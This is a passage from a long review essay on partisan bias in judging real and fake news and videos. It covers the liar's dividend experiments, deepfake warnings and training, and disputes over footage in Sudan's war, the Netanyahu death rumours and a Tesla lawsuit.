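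Someone who knows nothing about Spanish and Greek Nobel prizes might also pick the team's answer as a harmless tie-breaker. If so, paying for correct answers should remove most of the bias. In earlier research, payment often shrank the bias considerably for published statistics and debunked headlines. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, suspected that this would not hold for unfamiliar claims. In three experiments, 1,344 conservative and liberal Americans judged 20 politically sensitive statements, and payment for accuracy did not remove the partisan pattern. People who are unsure seem to sincerely believe what suits them. A video that someone has never seen is more like these statements than like a familiar statistic.

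Differences in knowledge may also be smaller than surveys suggest. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) ran experiments on the political knowledge questions in commercial surveys, many of which encourage guessing. When they removed the features that encouraged it, the gaps between the parties were roughly 40% smaller, so some of the apparent difference in knowledge comes from the two parties guessing in different directions.

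It is less clear what the motive consists of. In one common theory, people reject unwelcome facts to avoid the discomfort of being wrong. *New research challenges a major theory about political bias* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which strategies for managing emotions did not narrow the partisan gap in accepting fact-checks. Loyalty to a group could still bias people's judgment even if they felt no discomfort.

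### Paid judgments with and without an AI's opinion

Manghi, in *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, used AI both as a writer of false news and as a checker. In a laboratory in Rome, 76 participants each judged 30 short news items as true or false. The items came in three phases, always in the same order, with seven true and three false items in each.

In the first phase, people had written the false items, which had circulated in public before fact-checkers debunked them. In the second, ChatGPT had written them, but Manghi did not tell participants this. In the third, ChatGPT had again written the false items, and each item, true or false, came with an AI system's estimate, as a percentage, of how likely it was to be true, not how likely it was to be machine-written. Manghi got the estimates from Grok but told participants only that they came from an AI.

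Participants received €5 for each of three randomly chosen items that they had judged correctly, so cheering for one's side could cost them money.

| Phase | Correct | True items rejected | False items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written false news | 82% | 14% | 29% |
| AI-written false news, origin undisclosed | 84% | 12% | 26% |
| AI-written false news, with an AI's estimate | 80% | 18% | 25% |

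The last two columns follow from Manghi's error rates and the seven-to-three mix of true and false items. A participant who answered "true" every time would have scored 70%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between phases, so the AI-written falsehoods fooled people no more than the human-written ones did, and the AI's estimates didn't help. Participants rejected more true items in the third phase, but the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

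The errors followed ideology, with people accepting false items that suited their politics and rejecting true items that didn't. Manghi had asked participants for their positions on immigration, economic policy, gender and LGBT issues, and foreign policy, and compared these with the position each item would support if it were true. When the wrong answer suited their politics, people at the far end of the scale were about 8 percentage points more likely to give it than people in the middle, which is a large difference given the average error rate of about 18%.

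Once the AI's estimates appeared, the link between ideology and error grew stronger, from about 6 points in the first phase to about 15 in the third. This is hard to explain by prior knowledge alone. Under Bayes' rule, useful new evidence should reduce the influence of prior beliefs, and evidence that people think is worthless should leave that influence unchanged. Manghi suggests that the mention of AI made participants warier, and that they directed their wariness at news they disliked.

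That reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The third phase always came last and had a different mix of topics, with many more items on gender and LGBT issues, although the result survived controls for topic and for the order of items within each phase. Manghi didn't measure what participants already believed about each item, and accepts that prior beliefs, uneven attention or less scrutiny of agreeable claims could explain the pattern, as could motive. The size of the increase is also uncertain because the study had only 76 university participants.

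Participants seem to have used the AI's estimates to some extent. Their error rate was 26 points higher on items where the estimate was close to 50% than on items where it was decisive, or 16 points after Manghi adjusted for item type. Some of that difference probably arose because items that were hard for Grok were also hard for people. More confident estimates in the right direction did not reliably reduce errors overall.

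### The case for laziness

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made the best-known argument against motive in their 2019 article *Lazy, Not Biased*. They relied on the cognitive reflection test, a set of short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

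According to Faragó, Krekó and Orosz (2023), in *Hungarian, lazy, and biased*, Pennycook and Rand found that people who scored higher on a reasoning test gave lower accuracy ratings to false headlines, whether or not the headlines suited their politics. If people reasoned mainly to defend their side, better reasoners should instead have been more likely than others to believe false headlines that suited them.

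This refutes one version of motivated reasoning, in which cleverness makes partisans more biased. A milder version, in which motive biases everyone's judgment by a similar amount, predicts no link between bias and reflection, so the test scores don't rule it out. Thaler's participants, for example, showed a bias that varied little with education or income.

The replications are mixed. Kwek and colleagues describe one with 1,973 people that agreed with Pennycook and Rand, and one by Calvillo and Smelter that found the opposite. In Hungary, Faragó and colleagues showed 991 internet users 15 real and 15 false headlines, split equally among headlines favourable to Viktor Orbán's government, unfavourable to it and non-political. Reflective people were better at telling real headlines from false ones (a correlation of 0.27). Party mattered about as much (0.26), and opposition voters did better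 than government voters.

The link between reflection and scepticism varied with voters' politics and the type of headline. Opposition voters with higher reflection scores were more sceptical of false pro-Orbán headlines (a correlation of −0.27) but only slightly more sceptical of false anti-Orbán ones (−0.09). Among government voters, reflection had almost no relationship with belief in either kind of false political headline, although it did go with greater scepticism towards false non-political ones (−0.18). Faragó and colleagues conclude that both partisanship and reflection matter. They note that pro-government outlets in Hungary regularly carried disinformation, so differences in what voters knew may explain part of the contrast.

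An Argentine study found even less support for inattention. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023) asked 1,353 people to judge fact-checked statements by Argentine politicians. The journal had accepted their design and analysis before they collected any data. Participants were much more likely to call a statement true when it matched their own politics. More reflective participants were slightly more sceptical of all the statements, but not reliably better at telling true ones from false ones. Perez Santangelo and Solovey used bare statements partly because headline studies often show the outlet's name, which gives careful readers an easy clue.

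Signal detection theory explains much of this disagreement. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports an experiment in which people given less time to judge headlines became worse at telling true from false, but their leaning towards either answer didn't change. It also summarises work by Batailler and colleagues, who found that analytic thinking went with better discrimination, while a headline's fit with a person's politics affected only the leaning. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* similarly found that sensitivity to the truth, the general threshold for accepting claims and bias towards one's own side each independently predicted belief in misinformation. Laziness and bias are therefore largely separate faults, and someone who slows down may judge better overall but still favour their own party.

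### Do reflective people spot deepfakes?

Appel and Prietzel (*The detection of political deepfakes*) tested the inattention account on video in three preregistered studies with German participants. In the first, 199 people watched a deepfake in which Boris Johnson endorses his opponent, Jeremy Corbyn, and then wrote down what had gone through their minds. Although Appel and Prietzel had not mentioned fakery, 41% said or suspected that the video was fake.

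Each extra correct answer on a seven-question reflection test raised the odds of noticing by about 23%. This implies that roughly 23% of people with no correct answers would notice, compared with 57% of those with seven. People more interested in politics were also more likely to notice.

The second study, with 233 people, added a deepfake of Obama and included a direct question about whether each video had been manipulated. Reflective people were again more likely to recognise the Johnson deepfake, but not the Obama one, and political interest helped with neither. Averaged over both videos, the link between reflection and recognising the deepfakes was not statistically significant.

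Appel and Prietzel also asked what had made people suspicious. Reflective viewers were more likely to cite what the politician said, but no more likely to cite technical faults such as badly synchronised lips. They seem to have applied the expectation rule ("he would never say that") more readily rather than looked more closely. That rule works well when a video shows a prime minister endorsing his rival.

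In the third study, 445 people read a false news article about the Johnson video, and about half of them also watched the video. Reflective people rated the article slightly less accurate, whether or not they had seen the video. Watching the video did not measurably change how accurate people thought the article was or their opinion of Johnson's leadership.

All the videos in these studies were fake, which is a serious weakness for measuring discernment because a person who suspects every video would catch all of them. The Argentine participants who scored higher on reflection were also more sceptical in general, so some of their advantage could be plain suspicion. The 2020 American survey is evidence against this, because reflective people in it judged both real and fake clips more accurately.

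### From headlines to video

Judging whether a headline is true is a different task from judging whether a recording is real. A Democrat could accept that Obama promised Medvedev more flexibility and still think the clip of him saying so is a deepfake. Someone could believe a false claim while recognising that the video illustrating it was machine-made. Party loyalty could affect either judgment without affecting the other, so the size of a bias in headline studies is at best a rough guide to its size in judgments of authenticity.

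A familiar voice also gives viewers a kind of evidence that headlines lack, though good voice clones make it much less useful. Careful thought may then help less with videos than with headlines. A reader can reason about whether a headline makes sense, but looking longer at a flawless, plausible fake video reveals nothing more. Extra effort helps with such a fake only if viewers use it to check where the video came from.

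The headline research does match the findings on political video in one respect. Stanford's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* reports that partisan bias was stronger for real news than for fake news. People were more likely to reject true stories that challenged their politics than to accept false ones that supported them, and this bias appeared at every level of education. In 2020, the parties likewise disagreed much more about genuine clips than about deepfakes. People may resist unwelcome truths more than they accept welcome falsehoods, or the pattern may partly reflect which false items the researchers chose, as with the 2020 deepfakes.

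A cleaner test would use random team assignment with video. Researchers could invent two politicians, randomly assign each viewer to one of them, and tell everyone that half the clips are fake. Each clip would embarrass one politician, making it uncongenial to half the viewers and congenial to the other half. Neither group would have any history with the politicians or news coverage to draw on. If viewers still called clips fake more often when they embarrassed their own politician, differences in prior knowledge couldn't explain it.

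## Politicians who say a genuine video is a deepfake

A politician who calls a genuine video a deepfake gives people who want it to be fake a reason to believe that it is. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake. They argued that this benefit grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, because people who know that AI can forge a convincing video will find it easier to believe that a real one is forged. They also thought that deepfakes would give motivated reasoners a convenient excuse for rejecting true information.

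Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested politicians' false denials experimentally and proposed two ways they could work. A politician can spread informational uncertainty by suggesting that nobody can tell what is real any more. For example, in 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, answered images of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos. A politician can also blame the story on enemies to give supporters a reason to stay loyal, which Schiff and colleagues call oppositional rallying. For example, Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his offensive remarks phony tapes that his opponents had released to hijack a public ceremony.

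Denials that work by creating uncertainty should sway anyone who wants the right answer and isn't sure of it, while denials that work by rallying supporters should sway mainly the politician's own side. If denials succeed only because supporters want to believe them, they should not sway opponents.

### What a denial is worth as evidence

Even a viewer with no stake should give a denial some weight, as long as innocent people deny more often than guilty ones. Suppose that everyone who appears in a deepfake says it is fake, and that half of the people caught on genuine video say the same. A denial is then twice as likely if the video is fake, so a viewer who thought there was a 20% chance of a fake should raise that to 33%. If every guilty person denied, a denial would be equally likely whether the video was real or fake, so it would not change the viewer's estimate and guilty people would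 gain nothing from it.

It also depends on how common people think fakes are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses this as a formula for a recording that carries no digital signature and that detection software has passed as real. With one letter changed, it is

P(genuine) = (1 − π)(1 − q)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − q)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

Here π is the share of recordings that are fake, q is the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature, f is the software's false-alarm rate, and s is its hit rate. The liar's dividend is 1 minus this probability, which is the chance a viewer should still give to the recording being fake.

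Suppose detection software catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings, and no recordings are signed. If 20% of recordings are fake, one that passes the software has a 5% chance of being fake. If viewers believe that half are fake, the figure rises to 18%. Signatures, which give evidence of where a recording came from, remove the liar's dividend (the benefit a politician gets from calling a genuine recording fake) for signed recordings but increase it for unsigned ones. If 90% of genuine recordings were signed and 20% of all recordings were fake, an unsigned recording that passed the software would have a 36% chance of being fake, because most genuine recordings would be signed.

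### Real scandals in text and on video

Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, participants were randomly assigned to see either no response from the politician or a false claim of misinformation.

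Williamson describes the two false claims in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. The uncertainty version included the line "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there." In the rallying version, the politician complained that opponents would say anything and appealed to supporters' loyalty. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and Schiff and colleagues combined the four answers into an index.

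In the first and fourth experiments, some people read a transcript of the remarks and others watched the subtitled video. The table shows how much each claim raised support compared with no response, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average).

| False claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | no significant gain | no significant gain |
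| My opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | no significant gain | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. In the 2022 replication, a false denial lowered this share from 58% to about 49%. These are large gains for the politician from a single short statement, although real denials often arrive later than the scandal and compete with other news.

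For video, only one of four tests showed a gain. The 2022 experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling may have been stronger. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22% in 2021 to 8% in 2022. Schiff and colleagues add that a politician accused in text only had to say the story was false, while one caught on video had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, which is harder to believe.

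The 2021 experiment had roughly 400 people in each video group and could reliably detect gains of about 0.2 standard deviations. The 2022 experiment had roughly 700 in each and could reliably detect gains of about 0.15. They could therefore have missed a small dividend for video, but not a large one.

### Gains among opponents

Denials of written scandals worked on people from both parties. The rallying claim raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the opposing party. Partisanship alone can't easily explain the liar's dividend, because members of the opposing party had no wish to see the politician cleared.

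Party loyalty may explain the remaining 0.11, but even this is uncertain, because the difference between the groups was no longer significant when Schiff and colleagues looked only at attentive participants. They had also expected the uncertainty claim to work best on independents, but it worked equally well on the politician's own party.

Partisans on both sides may simply have treated the denial as information. It is less clear that mentioning misinformation made the denial more effective. In the third experiment, which used only text, Schiff and colleagues compared the uncertainty claim with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but it beat the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians may therefore have been getting most of this benefit from plain denials long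 before people had heard of deepfakes.

Support for a politician can also rise when belief in the scandal doesn't change. Three of the experiments found no significant effect on belief, but they asked only in general terms whether the story was true. The fifth asked whether the politician had really made the quoted remark. Among participants who saw no response, 44% believed the politician had, compared with 36% after the uncertainty claim and 35% after the rallying claim. Both claims reduced belief by about the same amount, so the two routes to support are less distinct in practice than in theory.

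### Two politicians who slurred their speech

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it premature to conclude that denials don't work against video. In early 2024, they showed each participant in Germany a genuine clip of an American politician slurring a speech, either the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives or a Democratic state representative from Connecticut. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or said the video was a deepfake. The deepfake statement used Schiff's uncertainty strategy, which had failed with video in both American experiments.

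After Grohmann and colleagues excluded careless answers, 182 participants remained. They rated the politician's leadership ability and how likely it was that someone had technically manipulated the video, both from 1 to 7. On the manipulation scale, 4 meant undecided.

| Politician and response | Leadership ability | Suspected manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Republican, deepfake claim | 4.39 | 5.21 |
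| Texas Republican, apology | 2.97 | 4.09 |
| Connecticut Democrat, deepfake claim | 4.07 | 4.12 |
| Connecticut Democrat, apology | 3.01 | 3.32 |

The deepfake claim improved leadership ratings by about 1.2 points, nearly one standard deviation. It also raised suspicion of the video by about 0.9 points, which moved the average from undecided to leaning towards manipulated for the Texan, but only up to undecided for the Democrat.

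Grohmann and colleagues tested whether the claim helped the politicians by making people doubt the video. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Suspicion of the video accounted for 0.20 of the 1.22 points, or about a sixth. Even that share is uncertain, since people who thought well of the politician for other reasons may have been readier to doubt the clip. Most of the gain came from something else, and the apology is an obvious candidate. Slurred speech can also come from tiredness or illness, so an apology confirms drunkenness that the clip only suggests.

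### Why the two sets of experiments disagree

Schiff and colleagues compared false claims that a video was fake with no response, while Grohmann and colleagues compared them with an apology. This is the most important difference between the designs, but it can't explain the result by itself. When Schiff and colleagues compared false claims with an apology for written scandals, the false claim beat the apology by only 0.10 standard deviations, about a tenth of the gap in Germany. The effect of an apology probably depends on the scandal. Apologising for an offensive remark concedes little beyond what is already in the transcript, and may earn some credit.

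Without a group that saw no response, the German results can't show whether the deepfake claim helped the politicians or the apology hurt them. The suspicion ratings have the same problem. An apology should have nearly settled that the video was genuine, since few people apologise for something they never did, yet participants who read one still placed themselves near the middle of the scale. Many may already have been unsure about any clip of this sort.

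Familiarity probably mattered as well. Grohmann and colleagues note that participants in the American experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. The German participants knew neither the politicians nor the scandals and were watching in English, so they had little besides the politician's statement to go on. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic about weak impressions.

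The German sample of 182 people was small and unusual. Grohmann and colleagues recruited through social media and a survey-sharing site, and the participants had an average age of 30 and were 63% students. A sample of that size could reliably detect only effects of 0.42 standard deviations or more, so the evidence that the effect exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size. The American samples matched the adult population on gender, age and ethnicity.

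None of the German participants could vote for either politician, so party loyalty is an unlikely reason for accepting the denials. This result and the gains among opponents in the American experiments suggest that a denial can work on people who don't want it to be true. The German experiment is also more recent, and people may now accept claims about deepfakes more readily than in 2021 or 2022.

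An experiment to settle the question would need to pair the same genuine videos with four responses: silence, an apology, a plain denial and a claim that the video is a deepfake. It should include both well-known and unknown politicians, and participants from both parties who could vote for them. Detecting a gain as small as the 0.14 that Schiff and colleagues found once for video would take about 800 people per group, or 6,400 across the four responses and two levels of familiarity.

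The questions would have to ask separately whether the video is authentic, whether the politician did what it seems to show, and whether the participant still supports the politician, because existing experiments partly blur these judgments. Adding some actual deepfakes, whose subjects deny them truthfully, would show whether denials help people tell real videos from fake ones or only make them more likely to answer "AI". A second round of questions days later would show whether the effect lasts. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, used such a two-wave design to study misinformation and deepfake labels on an authentic political speech, with 788 people in the second wave.

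### Warnings about deepfakes

If Chesney and Citron are right that public education increases the liar's dividend, a warning should make people doubt genuine footage even when no politician has denied anything. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested this in two experiments in 2020, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. Some participants saw a video with a message above it saying that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which can make people appear to say things they never said. The message didn't say that the video itself was fake.

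In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted to require doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a version with the face swapped by software. The second experiment used a genuine 2002 clip of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Ternovski and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,925 people who knew his party, since the clip would surprise only them.

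The warning raised agreement that the video was a deepfake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale for the face-swapped video, 0.73 points for the real recording of the actor and 0.26 points for the Romney clip. The share of people who thought the Romney clip was a deepfake rose from 24% to 35%. In the first experiment, the warning made people more inclined to call either version a deepfake but no better at telling them apart. People who saw the warning were also 14 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

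A warning about deepfakes can reasonably make viewers think a video is more likely to be fake, and one placed directly above a clip may seem to hint that this clip is suspect. Some of the added doubt may therefore be a sensible response to the warning rather than a general loss of trust. Ternovski and colleagues had planned to use the Romney clip to study motivated reasoning, but Romney had become so divisive among Republicans by then that their data couldn't address it. They also limit their conclusion to alarming messages and leave open whether training could work better.

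Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five kinds of training on 1,200 Americans, using still images. The most successful described common errors in AI images, such as merged fingers and impossible reflections, and showed an example of each. People who received it spotted 74% of the fakes, against 61% in the untrained group, but recognised 80% of the real images, against 84%.

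The averages imply that sensitivity (d') rose from about 1.3 to 1.5, while response bias (c) fell from 0.35 to 0.09. With no change in bias, the gain in sensitivity would have raised the share of fakes spotted only to about 65%. Roughly nine of the 13 extra percentage points came from greater readiness to answer "fake". This helped in the test because two thirds of the images were fake, but it would reduce accuracy in a feed where most images are real.

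Geissler and colleagues conclude that the training did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their test was inconclusive. The results are compatible with anything from a gain of about one point on real images to a loss of about nine. After two weeks, the trained and untrained groups no longer differed significantly on fakes.

Other training experiments provide better evidence of the benefits of training than of any added doubt about genuine footage. *Psychological inoculation against deepfakes* reports a preregistered experiment in which 297 people watched either a control video or one that warned of manipulation and analysed weakened examples. The trained group was better at recognising deepfakes, which could again reflect suspicion instead of skill. Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025), in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, found that similar training made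 people more aware of deepfakes and more inclined to look for further information. All their participants saw a deepfake, so the study couldn't measure whether training also made people doubt genuine footage.

### Fact-checking the denial

Unlike a general warning, a fact-check addresses one particular claim, so it can correct a viewer's belief about a clip without making them more likely to think other clips are fake. In their second experiment, Schiff and colleagues showed some participants the uncertainty claim followed by a statement rejecting it. The claim alone had raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, which was borderline statistically significant. With the fact-check, support was about the same as if the politician had said nothing. This is encouraging, but the claim had raised support only slightly, the scandals were presented in text, and the correction came straight after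 the claim.

Fact-checks can also help politicians who are telling the truth about a fake. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, exposed 2,085 people to fabricated scandals involving sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos substantially damaged reputations, text-only fakes did not, and journalistic fact-checks reduced the harm. But even a recognised fake can hurt its target, as the earlier results on implausible deepfakes suggest. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in which most of this harm was temporary. Neither Schiff's test nor Dan's included fact-checks of politicians who falsely call a genuine video a deepfake. To rebut that claim, a fact-checker would have to persuade people that the recording is real, and supporters may already distrust the news organisation doing the checking.

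## Sudan's war and other disputes over real and fake footage

People in a war argue over footage they came across themselves, often with family or a home at risk, whereas in the experiments on denials, researchers chose the clips and asked the questions. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied such wartime arguments on X during the civil war in Sudan.

In April 2023, war broke out in Sudan between the army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group led by Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. It has caused one of the world's worst displacement and famine crises. Most of the false material online was text or real footage shown out of context, but some people used AI, mainly to clone voices. In March 2024, members of the public made a fake recording of Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians. Others later passed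 it off as authentic, and national television shared it.

### Two posts and 211 comments

Mohamed set out to compare posts that shared deepfakes, a post that shared genuine footage, and posts that falsely called genuine footage AI. Some posts proved unsuitable, and the published results cover only two. For each, Mohamed took roughly the 100 most-liked text comments, left out those with profanity, and reviewed the rest three times to settle the labels. A comment counted as "distrusting" if it expressed distrust of the recording or of the story told about it. The other labels were "trusting", "indifferent" and "irrelevant".

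In the first post, from March 2024, the news presenter Jonny Gould shared what he said was a recording of Burhan ordering an attack on civilians and telling soldiers to occupy their homes. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that the recording was AI-generated. Of 106 comments, 82.1% were distrusting and 9.4% trusting, so most commenters appear to have resisted the forgery.

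The reasons people gave suggest otherwise. Mohamed assigned each distrusting comment one to three themes and published each theme's share. The shares add up to about 100%, so they must be percentages of all the themes assigned, and they fit a total of 146 themes across 87 comments. The last column below gives the implied number of comments for each theme.

| Theme in distrusting comments on Gould's post | Share of themes | Comments, out of 87 |
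|---|---|---|
| Distrust of Gould as a source | 37% | 54 |
| Errors or inconsistencies in the story | 19.2% | 28 |
| Disputes the story but not the recording | 16.4% | 24 |
| Support for Burhan or the army | 15.1% | 22 |
| Calls the recording fabricated | 10.3% | 15 |
| Other | 2.1% | 3 |

Only about one in six of the distrusting comments called the recording fabricated. More disputed Gould's story but not the recording, and some of those defended what Burhan appeared to say. One commenter argued that the army should use the buildings he mentioned because the RSF would bomb them first. These people rejected the post but may still have believed the recording was real. Mohamed concludes that most of the resistance came from political disagreement, so the same audience might well believe a forgery that suited its politics.

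In the second post, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an authentic leaked recording of him and two other men was AI-generated. Here "distrusting" meant distrusting Ardol's claim, and 91.4% of 105 comments did. Only 1.9% accepted it. By the same arithmetic, 45 of the 96 distrusting comments argued that AI could not have made the recording. They pointed to overlapping voices, a satnav in the background, inside jokes and local slang, which they thought were beyond the technology of the time. Others relied on what they knew of Ardol, with nine noting that the recording matched known facts and seven saying he was too unimportant for anyone to fake.

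Commenters mentioned AI far more often under Ardol's post than under Gould's, but Ardol had raised the subject himself, while Gould's caption invited an argument about the war. So the difference doesn't mean that commenters had become better at detecting AI.

The sensitivity score (d') calculated from the two posts depends almost entirely on what counts as detection. If every distrusting comment on Gould's post counts as a hit and every comment that accepted Ardol's claim counts as a false alarm, d' is about 3, higher than in any of the experiments described so far. If only the 15 comments that called Gould's recording fabricated count as hits, the hit rate falls to 14% and d' to about 1. That figure is also uncertain, because a person who doesn't mention fakery may still suspect it.

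### How far comments reveal beliefs

The Sudanese comments are real reactions from people with something at stake, and nobody had asked them whether the recordings were genuine. A survey puts that question to everyone, so it can't show how often people raise it unprompted. About one in seven comments under Gould's post did. Comments also show which reasons people give in public and which of those reasons get likes.

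The comments are much weaker evidence of what people believe. People who comment are probably more political than those who only watch, as Mohamed notes, and X tends to show people posts that fit their interests. Choosing the most-liked comments adds to the problem because it favors views that were popular with that audience. Some accusations may also be tactical, since an army supporter who thinks a recording is genuine still has a reason to call it fake. Mohamed also inferred people's politics and their reasons from the same comments, so it is unsurprising that the two agree. The paper gives no measure of whether a second person would have labelled the comments the same way.

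The study also had no control group. To show that politics drove the verdicts, a researcher would need to see how similar people reacted to an equally good forgery of Hemedti, or to genuine footage of Burhan. The genuine post in the original plan might have helped, because 80% distrust there would have meant that commenters distrusted everything.

Some of what looks like motivated reasoning in these comments may also be ordinary use of prior knowledge. Several commenters pointed out that Gould had wrongly called Burhan the head of the Muslim Brotherhood. Someone who gets a basic fact wrong is more likely to have shared a forgery, so the error is a fair reason to doubt the recording. Another comment, which accused Gould and his "fellow Jewish media friends" of supporting the RSF's crimes, expressed prejudice, which is not a fair reason. The label "source distrust" covers both.

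### Footage of men whom rumour had declared dead

In the early days of the war, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti was dead and that any footage of him was fake. Some said the man on screen was a double or a twin, and others said he was a humanoid robot or an AI creation. Deepfake detection did not support the AI claim, but prominent politicians repeated the claim that he was dead. Mohamed cites a Beam Reports survey in which 33.1% of 557 people said the news of his death had made them happy. Of the 378 who had since seen a video of him, 52.6% believed it was real and the rest distrusted it or weren't sure.

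Doubt about the Hemedti video is the best Sudanese candidate for motivated reasoning about genuine footage, because many people plainly wanted him to be dead. The published figures do not show whether the people who were happy about his reported death were also the ones who doubted the video, so people may have doubted it simply because public figures had told them he was dead. Ardol used the rumour in his own defence, writing that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased".

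The dispute over Netanyahu's videos in March 2026 followed a similar course, with a hostile state involved. Iranian state media aired the rumour that he was dead or injured, according to CP24's *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* (2026). After he posted the café video, the Tasnim news agency, run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published an article calling it fake. Euronews (2026) reports that the article listed supposed visual signs and included a screenshot of an AI detector's result. Besides the coffee, pro-Iran accounts objected to the shadows and the shape of a coat pocket, according to Mediaweek, and DW's *Viral claims about Netanyahu's alleged death* (2026) mentions a ring that vanishes in some frames.

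The doubt also spread well beyond Iran's supporters. Chopra (2026), in *What's real anymore?*, found that one post on X about the six fingers had drawn nearly five million views. BOOM reports that the chatbot Grok told a user the hand clearly had six fingers and called this "a classic AI artifact". Grok gave contradictory answers about the café video.

Some doubters openly stated their wishes. Guy Christensen, a pro-Palestinian influencer, wrote that Israel had been using AI-generated videos of Netanyahu, and added, "One can only hope", according to The American Israelite. His post expresses both a wish and a judgment, but it can't show that one caused the other. Tasnim's article is even harder to interpret, because an agency run by one side in a war benefits from the claim whether or not its staff believe it.

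Videos did little to end the rumour, and BOOM describes a loop in which Netanyahu was believed less the more evidence he produced. Bayes' rule shows how this can happen without motivated reasoning. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 60% chance that Netanyahu is dead, and is sure that he would release a video if he were alive. If the viewer thinks a government hiding his death would have only a 20% chance of producing a convincing fake, the video lowers the probability of death to 23%. If the viewer thinks the government would certainly succeed, the video changes nothing. An odd-looking coat pocket that the viewer considers 1.5 times as likely in a fake as in a real video would then raise the probability to 69%, and each new video gives the viewer more oddities to find.

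Evidence from outside the disputed images was more useful. In *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand*, Thompson (2026) needed only the full recording of the press conference to dismiss the sixth finger. For the café video, the strongest evidence was the café's own photographs, since any deception would have required the staff to take part. These checks settled the matter for fact-checkers, but many doubters remained unconvinced. Netanyahu opened a later press conference by saying that he was alive, but according to DW, people still insisted that he was not.

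### Elon Musk's recorded statements in court

In a lawsuit, a person who doubts a recording has to give a judge reasons. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a concrete barrier while its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on. His family sued Tesla and asked it to confirm that recordings of its chief executive, Elon Musk, praising Autopilot in a television interview, a TED talk and elsewhere were authentic. Tesla replied that it could neither admit nor deny that they were authentic.

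In an April 2023 filing, Tesla (2023) argued that Musk, like many public figures, is the subject of many deepfakes. Its lawyers noted that a web search quickly turns up tools for making them, and described a fake TED talk in which he appeared to discuss cryptocurrency. They pointed to nothing suspicious in the family's recordings and acknowledged that the company "does not expect the file has been altered or manipulated". Musk had told the company that he couldn't recall the details of the conversations.

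The argument rests only on the prior, giving a reason to think that fakes of Musk are common but no evidence about these recordings in particular. The judge, Evette Pennypacker, called the argument "deeply troubling" because it would let famous people say what they liked in public and then avoid responsibility. Michigan Public (2023) quotes her as unwilling to set "such a precedent". She ordered Musk to testify for up to three hours, but only about whether he was the man in the recordings. Nayak and O'Kane (2023) reported in *Elon Musk's lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety* that Tesla's lawyer said at the hearing that the company hadn't meant to suggest the videos were deepfakes.

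Identifying the files' sources resolved the question within weeks. The family had supplied audio and video files without saying where they came from, and Tesla complained that they had refused to say. Pennypacker ordered them to identify their sources, which they did for all but one recording. Miller, one of Tesla's lawyers, explained in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Lauren O. Miller in Support of Tesla, Inc.'s Motion*, that the company could now compare the files with the originals online and would be able to admit that they were authentic. Tesla (2023) told the court in a June filing that it had served new answers on May 26 and that Musk no longer needed to testify. It settled the lawsuit in April 2024, the day before the trial was due to start, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024).

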